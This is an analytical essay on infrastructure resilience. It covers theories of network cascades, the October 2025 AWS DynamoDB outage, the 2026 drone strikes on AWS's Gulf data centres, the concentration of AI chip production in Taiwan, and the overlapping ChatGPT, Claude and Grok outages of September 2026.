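None of the inquiry's four main causes is a failed communication network. Buldyrev and colleagues cite *Modelling interdependent infrastructures using interacting dynamical models* (Rosato, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2008), which reports that communication failures hampered control of the grid while power was being restored. So Italy's collapse is better evidence for Motter and Lai's mechanism, and the dependence between the two networks mattered mainly for the recovery.

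Coupling can even make a system safer. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) simulated the Polish power grid using the physics of electrical flow. The simulation disabled 5% of the grid's nodes at random and varied how many were connected to a communication network that let a control centre spot overloads and reduce demand in time. More connections made the grid more robust, even when power cuts could disable communication nodes. They made it less robust only in a version where losing a communication node immediately shut down the adjacent power equipment. Every dependency in the model of Buldyrev and colleagues is of this second kind, spreading failure without providing any benefit.

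### How the real internet differs

In *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005) raised a more basic objection to the claim about hubs, arguing that having many links does not make a node essential. They compared networks whose nodes have the same numbers of links but are arranged differently. In one, the hubs are in the middle and connect the rest of the network. Another resembles Abilene, an American academic network whose backbone joined routers in 11 cities. Its central routers have a few fast links each, and the routers with many links are at the edge, where they combine slow connections from local users.

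Engineers build networks like Abilene, rather than around central hubs, because long-distance cables are expensive and a router can process only so much data per second, so it can serve a few fast links or many slow ones. Under realistic limits, the Abilene-like network carried more than 100 times as much traffic as the one with central hubs. Losing one of its routers with the most links cuts off only that router's local users. Even after heavy damage to its most important routers, it performed better than the intact hub network.

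Each node in Albert and colleagues' internet map, however, is a whole network run by one organisation, such as a telephone company, rather than a single router. *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* extends the objection to maps of that kind. A node's equipment may be spread over a continent, so a physical attack that disables the node is hardly meaningful.

Software can disable a network. In October 2021, Meta's DNS servers, which give other computers the addresses of its services, lost their connections and marked themselves as unhealthy. They then withdrew the route announcements that other networks use to reach them, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper on how computer systems recover from failures. Devices around the world kept trying to reconnect, which raised global DNS traffic by 40%.

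Doyle and colleagues made a similar point about the internet's real weakness. Its designers expected components to "fail off", or disappear, so the internet copes well with that, but it copes badly with components that "fail on", meaning they keep running and do harm.

### How one record disappeared

AWS divides its cloud into regions, each with several availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres designed to be isolated from failures in the region's other zones. The outage began in Northern Virginia, AWS's most popular region, with DynamoDB, a database that customers rent and many of AWS's own services use.

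A program connecting to DynamoDB first looks up its address in DNS, which directs it to load balancers, machines that distribute requests among many servers. The list of load balancers changes as machines are added or fail, so a program called the Planner regularly writes a new list, or plan, for each of the service's addresses. Other programs called Enactors copy the latest plan into DNS. Three Enactors run independently in three availability zones, so updates continue if one zone fails. All three use a single regional plan, which AWS chose because it makes capacity much simpler to manage.

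The fault needed two Enactors to interact in an unlucky order, which engineers call a race condition.

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, and began to apply it. It made this check only once, at the start.
2. Unusual delays held it up. In the meantime the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every address.
3. The second Enactor then started its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
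4. At the same time, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use, and every address behind DynamoDB's regional name vanished.

This happened at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October. It also left every Enactor unable to apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the record by hand. They identified the cause within 50 minutes and restored the DNS records at 2:25 a.m. The last stored copies of the empty record had expired on other computers by 2:40, ending the database fault after two hours and 52 minutes.

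### The failures that followed

About four-fifths of the outage was still to come. AWS's EC2 service rents out virtual servers, many of which can share one physical machine. A management program keeps a lease on every physical machine and renews it every few minutes with a check that depends on the DynamoDB database. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases across the region gradually expired. Virtual servers that were already running continued to work, but AWS could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

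When DynamoDB returned, the management program tried to renew the lapsed leases across the region. There were so many that attempts timed out before they could finish and went back into the queue. AWS calls this congestive collapse. To take invented numbers, suppose the program can set up 100 leases a second and abandons any attempt after five minutes. If it works on 20,000 leases at once, it finishes them all in 200 seconds. If it works on 60,000 at once, the job needs ten minutes, so every attempt expires halfway through and the program starts again with nothing done. It could finish the same 60,000 in ten minutes by taking them in three batches of 20,000.

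AWS had no established procedure for this failure. At 4:14 a.m., after several other attempts, engineers began limiting new work and restarting parts of the program, which cleared its queues. By 5:28 every machine had a lease again.

The backlog then moved to another program, which sends each new virtual server its network settings. New servers started but could not communicate properly, and this program did not catch up until 10:36.

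These half-connected servers disrupted the health checks on AWS's network load balancers, which regularly test machines and take unhealthy ones out of service. The checking system began testing servers before their network settings had arrived, so working machines failed one check, passed the next and kept moving in and out of service. The extra activity overloaded the checking system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic response meant for the failure of a whole availability zone. This response took more working capacity out of service. Engineers switched it off at 9:36, and the connection errors stopped once all the healthy machines were back in use.

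| Service in Northern Virginia | Period of trouble (Pacific time) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB database | 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. | 2 h 52 min |
| Starting new virtual servers | 11:48 p.m. to 1:50 p.m. | 14 h 2 min |
| Network load balancers | 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. | 8 h 39 min |
| Whole event, as AWS dates it | 11:48 p.m. to 2:20 p.m. | 14 h 32 min |
| Last clusters of the Redshift data warehouse | 11:47 p.m. to 4:05 a.m. on 21 October | 28 h 18 min |

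Some effects reached customers who kept nothing in Virginia. For about an hour and a half, customers using certain sign-in methods got errors when logging into the AWS console in other regions. In every region, some Redshift users could not run queries because a defect made Redshift look up their user groups in Virginia. AWS's support centre switched to another region as planned, but a system that holds account information began sending it invalid responses, which locked out legitimate customers. AWS had designed the support centre to bypass that system if it failed to respond, but had not planned for invalid responses.

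### What the outage cost

The companies behind ChatGPT and the AI search service Perplexity both reported disruptions, according to Michigan Public's *Outage at Amazon Web Services disrupts websites across the internet* (2025). Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said AWS was the root cause, Business Today (2025) reported. The outage also affected Alexa+, Amazon's AI assistant, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025). TechSpot reported that alarms some Alexa owners had already set did not go off.

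Besides computing power, a chatbot needs ordinary services such as sign-in, storage and payment, and a failure in any of them can stop it. OpenAI relied on AWS for such services, but the ownership and usage figures for AI chips would not show ChatGPT as exposed to Amazon, which was not yet one of OpenAI's main suppliers of computing power.

Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated that US companies directly lost $500 million to $650 million, or roughly $35 million to $45 million per hour of the outage, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake*. The estimate excludes losses at companies elsewhere and harm such as missed medical appointments.

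AWS remained very reliable on average. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes the consultant Roman Siewko, who put availability at 99.84% over the preceding year and 99.95% over five years, and argued that engineers should know the history and the numbers before they change their systems. By those figures, the region was down for about 14 hours in the year and about 22 hours over five years. This outage accounts for nearly all of the year's downtime and roughly two-thirds of the five-year total. But average availability doesn't measure how many services fail together, and this outage hit Perplexity, Alexa and the payment app Venmo on the same morning.

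### How well the theories fit

DynamoDB was a hub in the sense that many other services depended on it. As the theory predicts, losing it did far more damage than losing a typical service would have. But Albert and colleagues also concluded that accidents seldom harm networks with hubs, and this outage was an accident. Their conclusion assumes that every node is equally likely to fail. In a cloud, the most heavily used services may also need the most automation and change most often, which gives faults more chances to start there.

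The record of past failures fits that suspicion. AWS lists 18 public accounts of major failures between April 2011 and October 2025, and at least 11 concern its Virginia region, although the region's size must explain some of that. In November 2020, Kinesis, which many other AWS services use to communicate, caused a failure that lasted 17 hours, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake*.

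Doyle and colleagues' objection does not show that the cloud avoids this problem. They showed why engineers don't put hubs at the centre of a network of routers and cables, but they also pointed out that the layers of software above the hardware have far fewer physical limits. Another service can rely on the same database without a new cable. Their distinction between failing off and failing on describes this outage better than the hub theory does. If the slow Enactor had crashed, the other two would have carried on without it. Instead, it caused the outage by continuing to work with old information. The support centre also coped with losing its usual region, but not with a system that gave wrong answers.

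Overload explains most of the event's length, but the lease failure differs from Motter and Lai's model, in which a failed node's work moves to its neighbours. Here the work was delayed, and leases that had lapsed over hours all needed renewal when the database returned. A spare margin measured against normal load is a poor guide to that risk. The lease program could easily keep up with routine renewals, but not with renewing leases across the region at once.

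Repeated requests can produce the same kind of surge on a smaller scale. *RetryGuard* (2025) reports an experiment with a web application that ran on AWS's Lambda service and wrote to DynamoDB. Lambda adapts to a jump in demand almost at once, but DynamoDB adjusts more slowly and meanwhile rejects some requests. Lambda retried the rejected requests, which added to the load, and DynamoDB took nearly 20 minutes to settle. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* attributes a second DNS failure in October 2025 to retries, but AWS's account describes no such failure, and the overloads it does describe were in other systems.

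The health-check failure is closer to the model, because traffic did move from machines taken out of service to those that remained. Suppose an application is spread evenly over three availability zones, each 60% busy. If the checks take one zone out of service, the other two become 90% busy and customers notice nothing. If the checks take out a second, the last zone receives 180% of the traffic it can handle, even though every machine in all three zones works.

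AWS in effect also used Motter's defence. It limited requests for new virtual servers and held back background jobs on Lambda so that it could serve requests from people who were waiting. AWS refused more customer requests for a while, and the backlog shrank.

Interdependence explains the collapse least well. In the coupled model, damage in the second network returns to the first and makes it worse. DynamoDB was working again after 2:40 a.m., and AWS reports no later damage to it from the services that were still failing. The failures mostly ran in one direction, from the database to the leases, then to the network settings, and then to the load balancers. Dependencies in the model also pass on failure immediately, but those at AWS did not. Virtual servers that were running before the fault kept running without a lease, much as a communication node with a backup battery survives a power cut.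 If AWS had designed them to stop when their leases ran out, the first three hours would have been far more destructive.

Dependence did slow the repair, as it had in Italy. Some of AWS's internal tools could not work while DynamoDB was unreachable, and engineers could not make further progress until they got those tools running again at about 1:15 a.m.

### What redundancy covered and what it missed

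The three Enactors protected DynamoDB's address against the loss of a building, a power supply or a whole availability zone, none of which failed. All three ran the same logic on the same series of plans, so they shared the flaw, and adding a fourth would not have removed it.

In the common-cause arithmetic, such extra units are useless but harmless. In the AWS outage they were part of the fault, because the race condition required one Enactor to overtake another. A single Enactor could not have failed this way, though it would have been exposed to the failures that the other two guard against. Three Enactors form three pairs that can interfere with each other, and four form six. Tests of redundant units that have to coordinate therefore need to cover their coordination as well as the loss of a unit.

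DynamoDB's global tables keep copies of a customer's data in several regions. Customers who used them could still read and write data in other regions during the fault, and all copies were up to date again by 2:32 a.m. Copies in other regions also help when a whole site is lost, as in the later strikes on AWS sites in the Gulf.

A copy of the data in another region keeps a business running only if its application can also run there. During the outage, changes took longer than usual to pass between Virginia and the other copies, so a shop that switched regions might have been missing its latest orders. Some customers could not log into the console in another region to make the switch. Companies whose applications already ran in two regions and moved traffic automatically needed neither the console nor new servers in Virginia, but those whose recovery plans began with an engineer signing in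 might have needed both.

The regions also lacked diversity in their software. AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide after the event, which suggests that the same flaw could have occurred in any region. The other regions escaped because the race depends on unlucky timing and each region has its own plans, so a record deleted in one region is not deleted in the others. This separation protects against faults that need a local trigger, but it would not protect against a faulty update sent to every region at once, like the one that the security company CrowdStrike sent to its customers in 2024.

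### Repairs that need no new supplier

A second cloud provider would have helped customers who could move their whole application to it, but this is one of the most expensive arrangements for a customer. The repairs AWS planned were much cheaper for customers, and most of the repairs would limit how far a fault spreads, whatever its cause.

AWS said it would fix the race and add protections against incorrect plans before switching the DNS automation back on, but it did not describe the protections. One possible protection is to block the clean-up from deleting any plan still in use, which would have prevented this outage even with the stale check.

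AWS planned to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks suggest that a zone is down. This could help with many other faults too, because it does not depend on knowing why the checks are wrong. But when a zone really has failed, some broken machines stay in service longer and customers see more errors. That tradeoff is reasonable if the health checks are sometimes at fault, since wrongly removing most of the capacity does much more harm than removing a broken part slowly.

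AWS also planned to use the length of the queue in the system that distributes network settings to limit how much new work enters it, so that a surge waits to enter instead of slowing everything down. It planned large-scale tests of how the lease program recovers, too. Its existing scale tests had not prevented the collapse that followed the database's return, which delayed recovery more than the original fault did.

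AWS promised to look for further ways to avoid similar events, but its published list contains no specific change to the sign-in system's dependence on Virginia. That dependence affected customers in regions where nothing else had broken, and it could hamper them again when they need to move their work.

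## Gulf data centres, Taiwanese chip plants and the risk of location

The October 2025 outage left the machines in Virginia intact, and AWS had most services working again within 15 hours. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain, and by late 2026 AWS had not fully restored either region. Many customers still recovered within days by running their software elsewhere. The makers of AI chips have far fewer alternatives, since most of the advanced plants they depend on are in Taiwan.

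### The strikes on the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran retaliated against several countries, and Emirati forces counted 165 ballistic missiles, two cruise missiles and more than 540 drones aimed at the UAE, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*.

AWS has one region in the UAE and one in Bahrain, each with three availability zones. According to AWS's event log for customers, the first strike came at about 4:30 p.m. UAE time on 1 March. It started a fire in one zone, and firefighters shut off the power and the generators. For the next 17 hours the region worked much as AWS had planned. The S3 storage service and applications that customers had spread over several zones ran normally. The rush of customers to the two remaining zones sometimes meant longer waits for new servers, and some network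 requests failed.

Just before 10 a.m. on 2 March, AWS opened an investigation in its separate Bahrain region. Three minutes later, with the first UAE zone still down, it began investigating problems in a second UAE zone.

AWS built S3 to survive the loss of one zone. With two down, attempts to store or retrieve data often failed, as did requests to the DynamoDB database. Customers could not start new servers anywhere in the UAE region, although those already running in the third zone kept working. The console customers use to manage their systems also faltered. AWS listed Bedrock, its service for renting out AI models, among the disrupted services. The ride-hailing and delivery company Careem, the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan, and three large UAE banks all reported problems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

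AWS's public estimates of the recovery time grew with each stage of the damage.

| Date in 2026 | State of the two regions | AWS's outlook |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | One UAE zone down | Several hours |
| 2 March | Two UAE zones and one Bahrain zone down | At least a day |
| 30 April | Bahrain unavailable, UAE unreliable | Several months |
| 15 September | Data held only in Bahrain, or only in the first UAE zone, beyond recovery | Next report on Bahrain in early 2027 |

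AWS's Bahrain region survived the first attack with one damaged zone. Drone activity disrupted the region again later in March, though AWS did not confirm a direct hit, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026). *Iran Strikes Leave Amazon Availability Zones "Hard Down" in Bahrain and Dubai* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reported that another strike on 1 April caused a fire. In an internal memo, AWS told staff to minimise the company's own services in Bahrain and Dubai to leave room for customers who were moving out. The whole Bahrain region then became unavailable when it lost a second zone in April. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed the site's central infrastructure, but AWS had not confirmed this when w.media published *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026).

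Iran's semi-official Fars News Agency said the Bahrain strike was aimed at the site's role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Fortune (2026) reported that the US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence functions, though it is not known whether the strikes affected any of that work. Sharing data centres among many customers saves money, but a bank that uses the same provider as an army may be harmed by attacks aimed at the army.

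### Why the zones failed together

AWS's zones follow the N−1 rule used in power grids, under which a system must keep working after losing any one component. This is sensible if a second loss is unlikely before engineers have repaired the first. AWS's *Availability Zones* lists the shared causes of failure that the company tries to rule out, including power cuts, loss of water, severed fibre, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods, but the list does not include attack.

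Zones in one region are up to about 100 km apart. AWS wants to copy data between them synchronously, so a change counts as saved only when the copies have it too, and greater distance would slow this down. Light in glass fibre covers roughly 200 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of one millisecond limits the cable between two zones to 100 km. Data Center Dynamics reported that Peter DeSantis, then AWS's head of infrastructure, gave that one-millisecond target in 2020 and argued that separation brings diminishing returns after "a handful of miles". DeSantis was right about tornadoes and burst water mains, but a country that can send hundreds of drones across the Gulf can reach two zones 100 km apart.

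Suppose, for illustration, that accidents destroy each of three zones with a probability of one in a thousand a year, independently. The chance of losing at least two in the same year is about three in a million. Now add a 1% yearly chance of a war in which the enemy destroys each zone with a probability of one half, independently. The chance of losing at least two rises to roughly one in 200, more than 1,600 times as high. Almost all of that risk comes from the war, so better generators or a second water supply would barely reduce it. If there were also a copy of the data on another continent, with its own independent one-in-a-thousand yearly risk, the chance of losing both the copy and at least two zones in the same year would be about five in a million.

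Failures can also overlap when strikes are weeks apart, if a second zone fails before the first is repaired. War makes this more likely because it lengthens repairs and raises the chance of another hit. In the UAE, AWS had to wait for permission to restore power and consider whether its staff could safely enter the buildings. In Bahrain, the second zone failed about a month after the first, which still hadn't been repaired.

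AWS attributed the loss of the Bahrain region to more damage than it designs its services to withstand. This is a fair engineering explanation, but customers need to know that limit before they decide where to keep the only copy of their data.

### Moving the work and losing the data

Careem was fully operational by 3 March, two days after the first strike, according to Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE*. The news site EnterpriseAM moved its website to another AWS location and restored the missing data by hand from its office systems. It reported that Alaan, Hubpay, the delivery service Talabat and the trading app Sarwa were also working again, but Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app was still down. By September, AWS reported that most customers had re-established operations in other regions.

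In these recoveries, restoring the service did not restore all the data. By 3 March AWS had changed S3's software so that customers could save new files in the damaged UAE region and read them back. Many older files remained inaccessible because they were stored on machines in the damaged buildings. A company can run its software on other servers, but it cannot use them to recreate a customer record whose only copy was on a server that burned.

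Having time to prepare helped customers a great deal. After the first zone in Bahrain failed, AWS began advising customers there to move their workloads elsewhere, and most had done so before the second zone failed in April. Customers in the UAE had 17 hours between the first and second failures, and for much of that time AWS told them that the other zones were working normally.

Many banks, hospitals and government agencies in the Gulf must keep their data inside the country. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, argues that these customers had to endure the outage because moving to a working region abroad would have broken the law. Christian suggests that governments may have to allow foreign backups. A narrower change might be enough, such as letting customers store an encrypted copy abroad for use only in an emergency.

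Using several regions is also expensive and hard to do well. AWS's *Regional services* advises that most customers can meet their goals within one region. AWS offers no synchronous copying between regions as a standard feature, so a customer who switches regions may lose the latest changes. The customer must also move all connected applications together and rehearse the switch. Keeping two distant regions exactly in sync avoids the data loss but makes each depend on the other, so a fault in either can stop both. A shop may reasonably choose a daily backup abroad and accept a few days of disruption, but a bank's customers would probably want better protection.

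AWS's other regions evidently had room for most of the Gulf's work. They might not have room for the work of Northern Virginia, the company's most popular region, if it were lost. AI work would be the hardest to move because it needs chips that are already scarce, a point about scarcity that Justin Copie, who runs an AWS partner company, made in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Moving software takes hours or days when suitable machines are available, but adding machines depends on the chip plants.

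### How advanced chipmaking gathered in Taiwan

*Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (Boston Consulting Group and Semiconductor Industry Association, 2021) estimated that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced processors in 2019, and South Korea the other 8%. "Most advanced" then meant manufacturing processes below 10 nanometres, where smaller numbers label newer generations with finer circuits. This is the most quoted figure for Taiwan's share, but it is old and covers processors of all kinds. Taiwan's exact share of current AI chips is uncertain because TSMC now also makes some in Arizona and does not publish the split. The share is certainly a large majority, since nearly all of Nvidia's, Google's, Amazon's and AMD's processors come from TSMC, and most of TSMC's advanced plants are in Taiwan.

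Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987 with money from Taiwan's government and the Dutch company Philips. At the time, most chip companies manufactured their own designs. TSMC manufactured only other companies' designs, so its customers had no reason to fear that it would compete with them. By pooling their orders, it could fill plants that none of them could have filled alone. Large cloud providers save money in the same way when they pool demand. TSMC's engineers also learned from the high volume how to raise the yield, the fraction of chips on each silicon wafer that work. Higher yields lowered costs, which attracted more orders.

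The world could come to depend on Taiwan for the most advanced chips without anyone planning it. Each generation of chips needed a more expensive plant, and TSMC's rivals dropped out. GlobalFoundries and Taiwan's UMC both stopped pursuing the most advanced processes in 2018, and Intel fell behind schedule. TSMC's suppliers had settled near its plants, and its engineers could travel between sites in a few hours when a new process had problems. Taiwan's government also wants to keep the newest processes at home.

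Packaging is even more concentrated, because TSMC has almost no rivals. High-bandwidth memory spreads the risk a little, because SK Hynix and Samsung make most of theirs in South Korea and Micron makes some in Japan. But an AI accelerator needs the processor, the memory and the packaging, so making one of them elsewhere helps little if another is missing.

TSMC recovers quickly from the accidents it expects. After a strong earthquake in April 2024, it had more than 70% of its machines running again within ten hours. This is impressive engineering resilience in Holling's sense, but like the UAE region's first 17 hours, it is poor evidence of how well the system would withstand a war. A blockade could stop production without damaging a single plant, because Taiwan imports nearly all its energy and stores only enough liquefied natural gas for about two weeks at best. Qatar has been one of its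 two largest gas suppliers and ships that gas through the Gulf, so a single war in the Gulf could in principle threaten both data centres in the UAE and electricity in Taiwan.

### Plants outside Taiwan

TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020, began building in 2021 and reached volume production at the end of 2024. That is about four and a half years from announcement to output, even though the company had built many such plants. Its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, took less than three years from the start of construction, but it makes older kinds of chip.

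The American project has since grown from $12 billion to $165 billion, for six chip plants, two packaging plants and a research centre. In January 2026, TSMC expected the second plant to begin volume production in the second half of 2027. In 2022 it had projected that the first two plants would together produce more than 600,000 wafers a year, or around 3.5% of the roughly 17 million that all its sites could process in 2024. That percentage understates the plants' value, since a large part of the 17 million wafers carry older designs. TSMC expects the completed Arizona site to have about 30% of the company's capacity for 2-nanometre and newer processes.

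Chips cost moderately more to make outside Taiwan. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in 2025 that chips from Arizona cost between 5% and 20% more than those from Taiwan. TSMC told investors that its overseas plants would reduce its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 points later. American taxpayers also cover some of the cost, including through a $6.6 billion grant to TSMC.

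Nvidia and TSMC celebrated the first Arizona-made wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell AI processor in October 2025, but the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Amkor, a packaging company, is building a plant in Arizona, where it expected to start production in early 2028. Until such plants open, Arizona gives AI firms a second source of processors but not of finished accelerators.

### What a stoppage would cost

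The Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that a year without Taiwan's contract chipmakers would cost the world's electronics companies about $490 billion in sales. They estimated that replacing those chipmakers permanently would take at least three years and $350 billion. The sales estimate assumes a complete stop and covers chips of all kinds. It predates the AI boom, so the cost today is probably higher. It counts lost sales rather than lost economic output, and leaves out other damage from the war or disaster that caused the stop.

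*Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan* (Bloomberg Economics, 2024) estimates that a war would reduce world output by about 10% in the first year, and a blockade without a wider war by about 5%. These figures combine the loss of chips with disrupted shipping, trade sanctions and falling financial markets. Chip plants in Arizona would reduce only the losses that come from chips, so the $10 trillion figure overstates the case for subsidising them.

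The first effect on AI would be slower growth in computing power, which would take some months to appear because chips already made would still be arriving. But if the world's stock of AI computing power is tripling each year, as Epoch AI assumed in its projection, six months without additions would leave users with 58% of what they had expected to have by then, and a full year would leave them with a third. A lab that had planned on the full amount would have to choose between training its next model and serving its existing customers.

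### Why firms may buy too little protection

A company that pays for a second supplier protects itself and everyone who depends on it. Matthew Elliott, Benjamin Golub and Matthew Leduc (2022) worked out the consequences in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*. In their model a firm needs several specialised inputs and has several possible suppliers for each. The suppliers need specialised inputs of their own, and so on up a long chain. Write *m* for the number of inputs, *n* for the number of suppliers per input and *x* for the chance that any one supply relationship works. The share of firms able to produce, *r*, then satisfies

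*r* = (1 − (1 − *xr*)ⁿ)ᵐ

Each supplier delivers with probability *xr*, since both the supplier and the relationship must work. The inner bracket is the chance that a supplier fails to deliver, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* fail. The firm needs at least one supplier to deliver each of its *m* inputs.

In the equation, if each firm needs two inputs and has two suppliers for each, 97% of firms can produce when 90% of relationships work, and 86% can when 85% work. When 84.4% of relationships work, about 79% of firms can produce, but if slightly fewer work, production in the whole chain falls to zero. If each firm needs only one specialised input, output declines smoothly as relationships get worse. The sudden collapse occurs because firms need several inputs at once, much as mutual dependence caused collapse in the coupled networks of Buldyrev and colleagues.

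Elliott, Golub and Leduc model firms that choose how much to spend on reliable supply relationships. Each firm ignores the benefit to its customers, and to their customers in turn. Under a range of conditions, this leaves the network exactly at a threshold where it copes well with separate problems at individual firms, but a small shock to all firms stops production. A planner who counted all the benefits would never choose a network at that threshold.

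The model's exact cliff shouldn't be applied to AI chips, because the model assumes very long supply chains with many interchangeable firms, while the AI chain has a few stages, some with one dominant company. The model also leaves out stockpiles, which soften a sudden stop. Its explanation of why firms spend too little on resilience applies better. When Nvidia decides whether to pay for packaging outside Taiwan, it can count its own lost sales, but it has little reason to count the losses of a hospital that uses an AI model trained on its chips.

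Private firms can also spend too much on resilience. *Supply Chain Resilience* (Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier, 2023) studies firms that can buy a critical input at home, abroad or from both. Consumers gain when a product stays on sale during a disruption, but the firm cannot capture all of that gain, which pushes it towards investing too little. A firm that stays open also takes sales from rivals that had to close. Part of the resulting profit is only a transfer from those rivals, so it can lead the firm to invest too much. The balance depends on how consumers respond to prices and on what other policies are in place. Subsidising a second source is therefore not always justified. A subsidy for home production also differs from one for diversity, since a country that moves all its production home has again concentrated it in one place.

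Private incentives to protect the supply of AI chips look strongest for large buyers that keep most of the benefit. Amazon designs chips, runs a cloud and sells AI services, so a shortage would hurt it at every stage, and it has more reason to pay for protection than a small cloud does. Concentration among buyers can therefore reduce underinvestment. The prospect of high prices after a shock also gives firms a reason to stockpile chips, unless they expect a government to seize the stock or cap its price. But one buyer's orders cannot keep a second advanced plant busy. Several buyers would have to commit at once, and each would rather let the others pay the extra 5% to 20%.

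Some cloud customers have better incentives than others to keep a backup. If a trading app without one fails, the harm falls mostly on the company and its users, who can choose another app. If a large bank's app fails, shops and employers who never chose the bank's cloud provider may miss payments, so the case for requiring a tested copy elsewhere is stronger.

### What stockpiles and spare sites can cover

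The Gulf and Taiwan differ most in how long a replacement takes.

| What is lost | Time to replace it | Protection bought beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| A running application | Hours to days, if another region has room | Tested software and spare capacity outside the conflict |
| Data stored only at the site | Never | A copy in a distant region |
| A data centre | More than eight months so far in the Gulf | Working capacity elsewhere |
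| An advanced packaging plant | Two to three years, by Amkor's plans | A stock of finished accelerators, or a second plant |
| An advanced chip plant | Three to five years | A plant elsewhere already making similar chips |

A six-month stockpile of AI chips would supply buyers through an earthquake or a brief blockade, but would run out years before anyone had rebuilt a destroyed plant. Stored chips also lose value as newer ones improve. If performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, a chip loses about 23% of its value during a year in a warehouse, before interest and storage costs. While AI chips are scarce, stockpiling also keeps them from labs that could use them. Spare parts, chemicals and gases for the plants keep their value better, but are useful only if the plants survive.

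A spare site can cover a longer loss, but only if it is already working. An idle chip plant costs almost as much as a busy one, because most of the cost is in the machines, and its staff would get no practice. It makes more sense to run the second plant every day for ordinary customers and agree in advance who gets its output in an emergency. Since most advanced processors go to buyers outside AI, plants that normally make phone chips could in principle supply a good part of what AI needs, after some months of preparation. Packaging has almost no capacity that could be diverted in this way. For the next few years, a packaging plant outside Taiwan would probably do more to protect AI supply than another processor plant of the same cost.

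## The overlapping ChatGPT, Claude and Grok outages of September 2026

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed for many users within the same few hours. Outsiders could establish the causes of the strikes in the Gulf and the fault in Virginia, but the companies' statements that day did not settle whether these failures were connected. Claude and Grok are certainly linked in one way, because Anthropic, which makes Claude, rents computing power in Memphis, Tennessee, from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which makes Grok. SpaceXAI's Memphis computing centre broke down on the morning of the outages.

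### The morning by the clock

The times for Claude come from a copy of Anthropic's notices in Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6939* (2026). Most of the other times come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (2026).

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:26 a.m. | Anthropic starts investigating errors in several Claude models |
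| 6:30 | Grok's outage begins |
| 6:41 | Anthropic announces that it has identified the cause, without naming it |
| 7:43 | A routing error cuts some users off from ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool |
| 7:45 | Complaints about Google's Gemini rise sharply for about half an hour |
| 8:17 | OpenAI puts a fix in place |
| 8:25 | Only two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, still have raised error rates |
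| 9:16 | Claude's errors end |
| 9:55 | OpenAI declares its incident over, after a further period of errors |
| 10:05 | SpaceXAI reports Grok fixed |

OpenAI gave differing accounts of how long ChatGPT was disrupted. The company said in a statement that it fixed the routing error 34 minutes after it began. Its status notices, copied in Pulsetic's *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #6946* (2026), list engineers as still investigating until 8:50.

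Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue". SpaceXAI blamed the Memphis outage and apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Elon Musk promised corrective action but did not explain what had gone wrong. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic blamed an outside supplier in comments to WIRED that day. The evidence of problems with Gemini comes from user complaints and failures that outside monitors detected. Google listed no incident.

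People first suspected a failure at a cloud or network company that all the services might share. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime in their clouds, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, said it was operating normally, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* (2026).

Grok's API, which other companies' software uses to access the model, has separate eastern and western US regions, and both failed. If the cause was in Memphis, as SpaceXAI said, both regions depended on that one site.

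### Renting from a rival

Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's first Memphis data centre. It holds about 276,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Anthropic also rents part of Colossus 2, a site about four times as large, which it shares with SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

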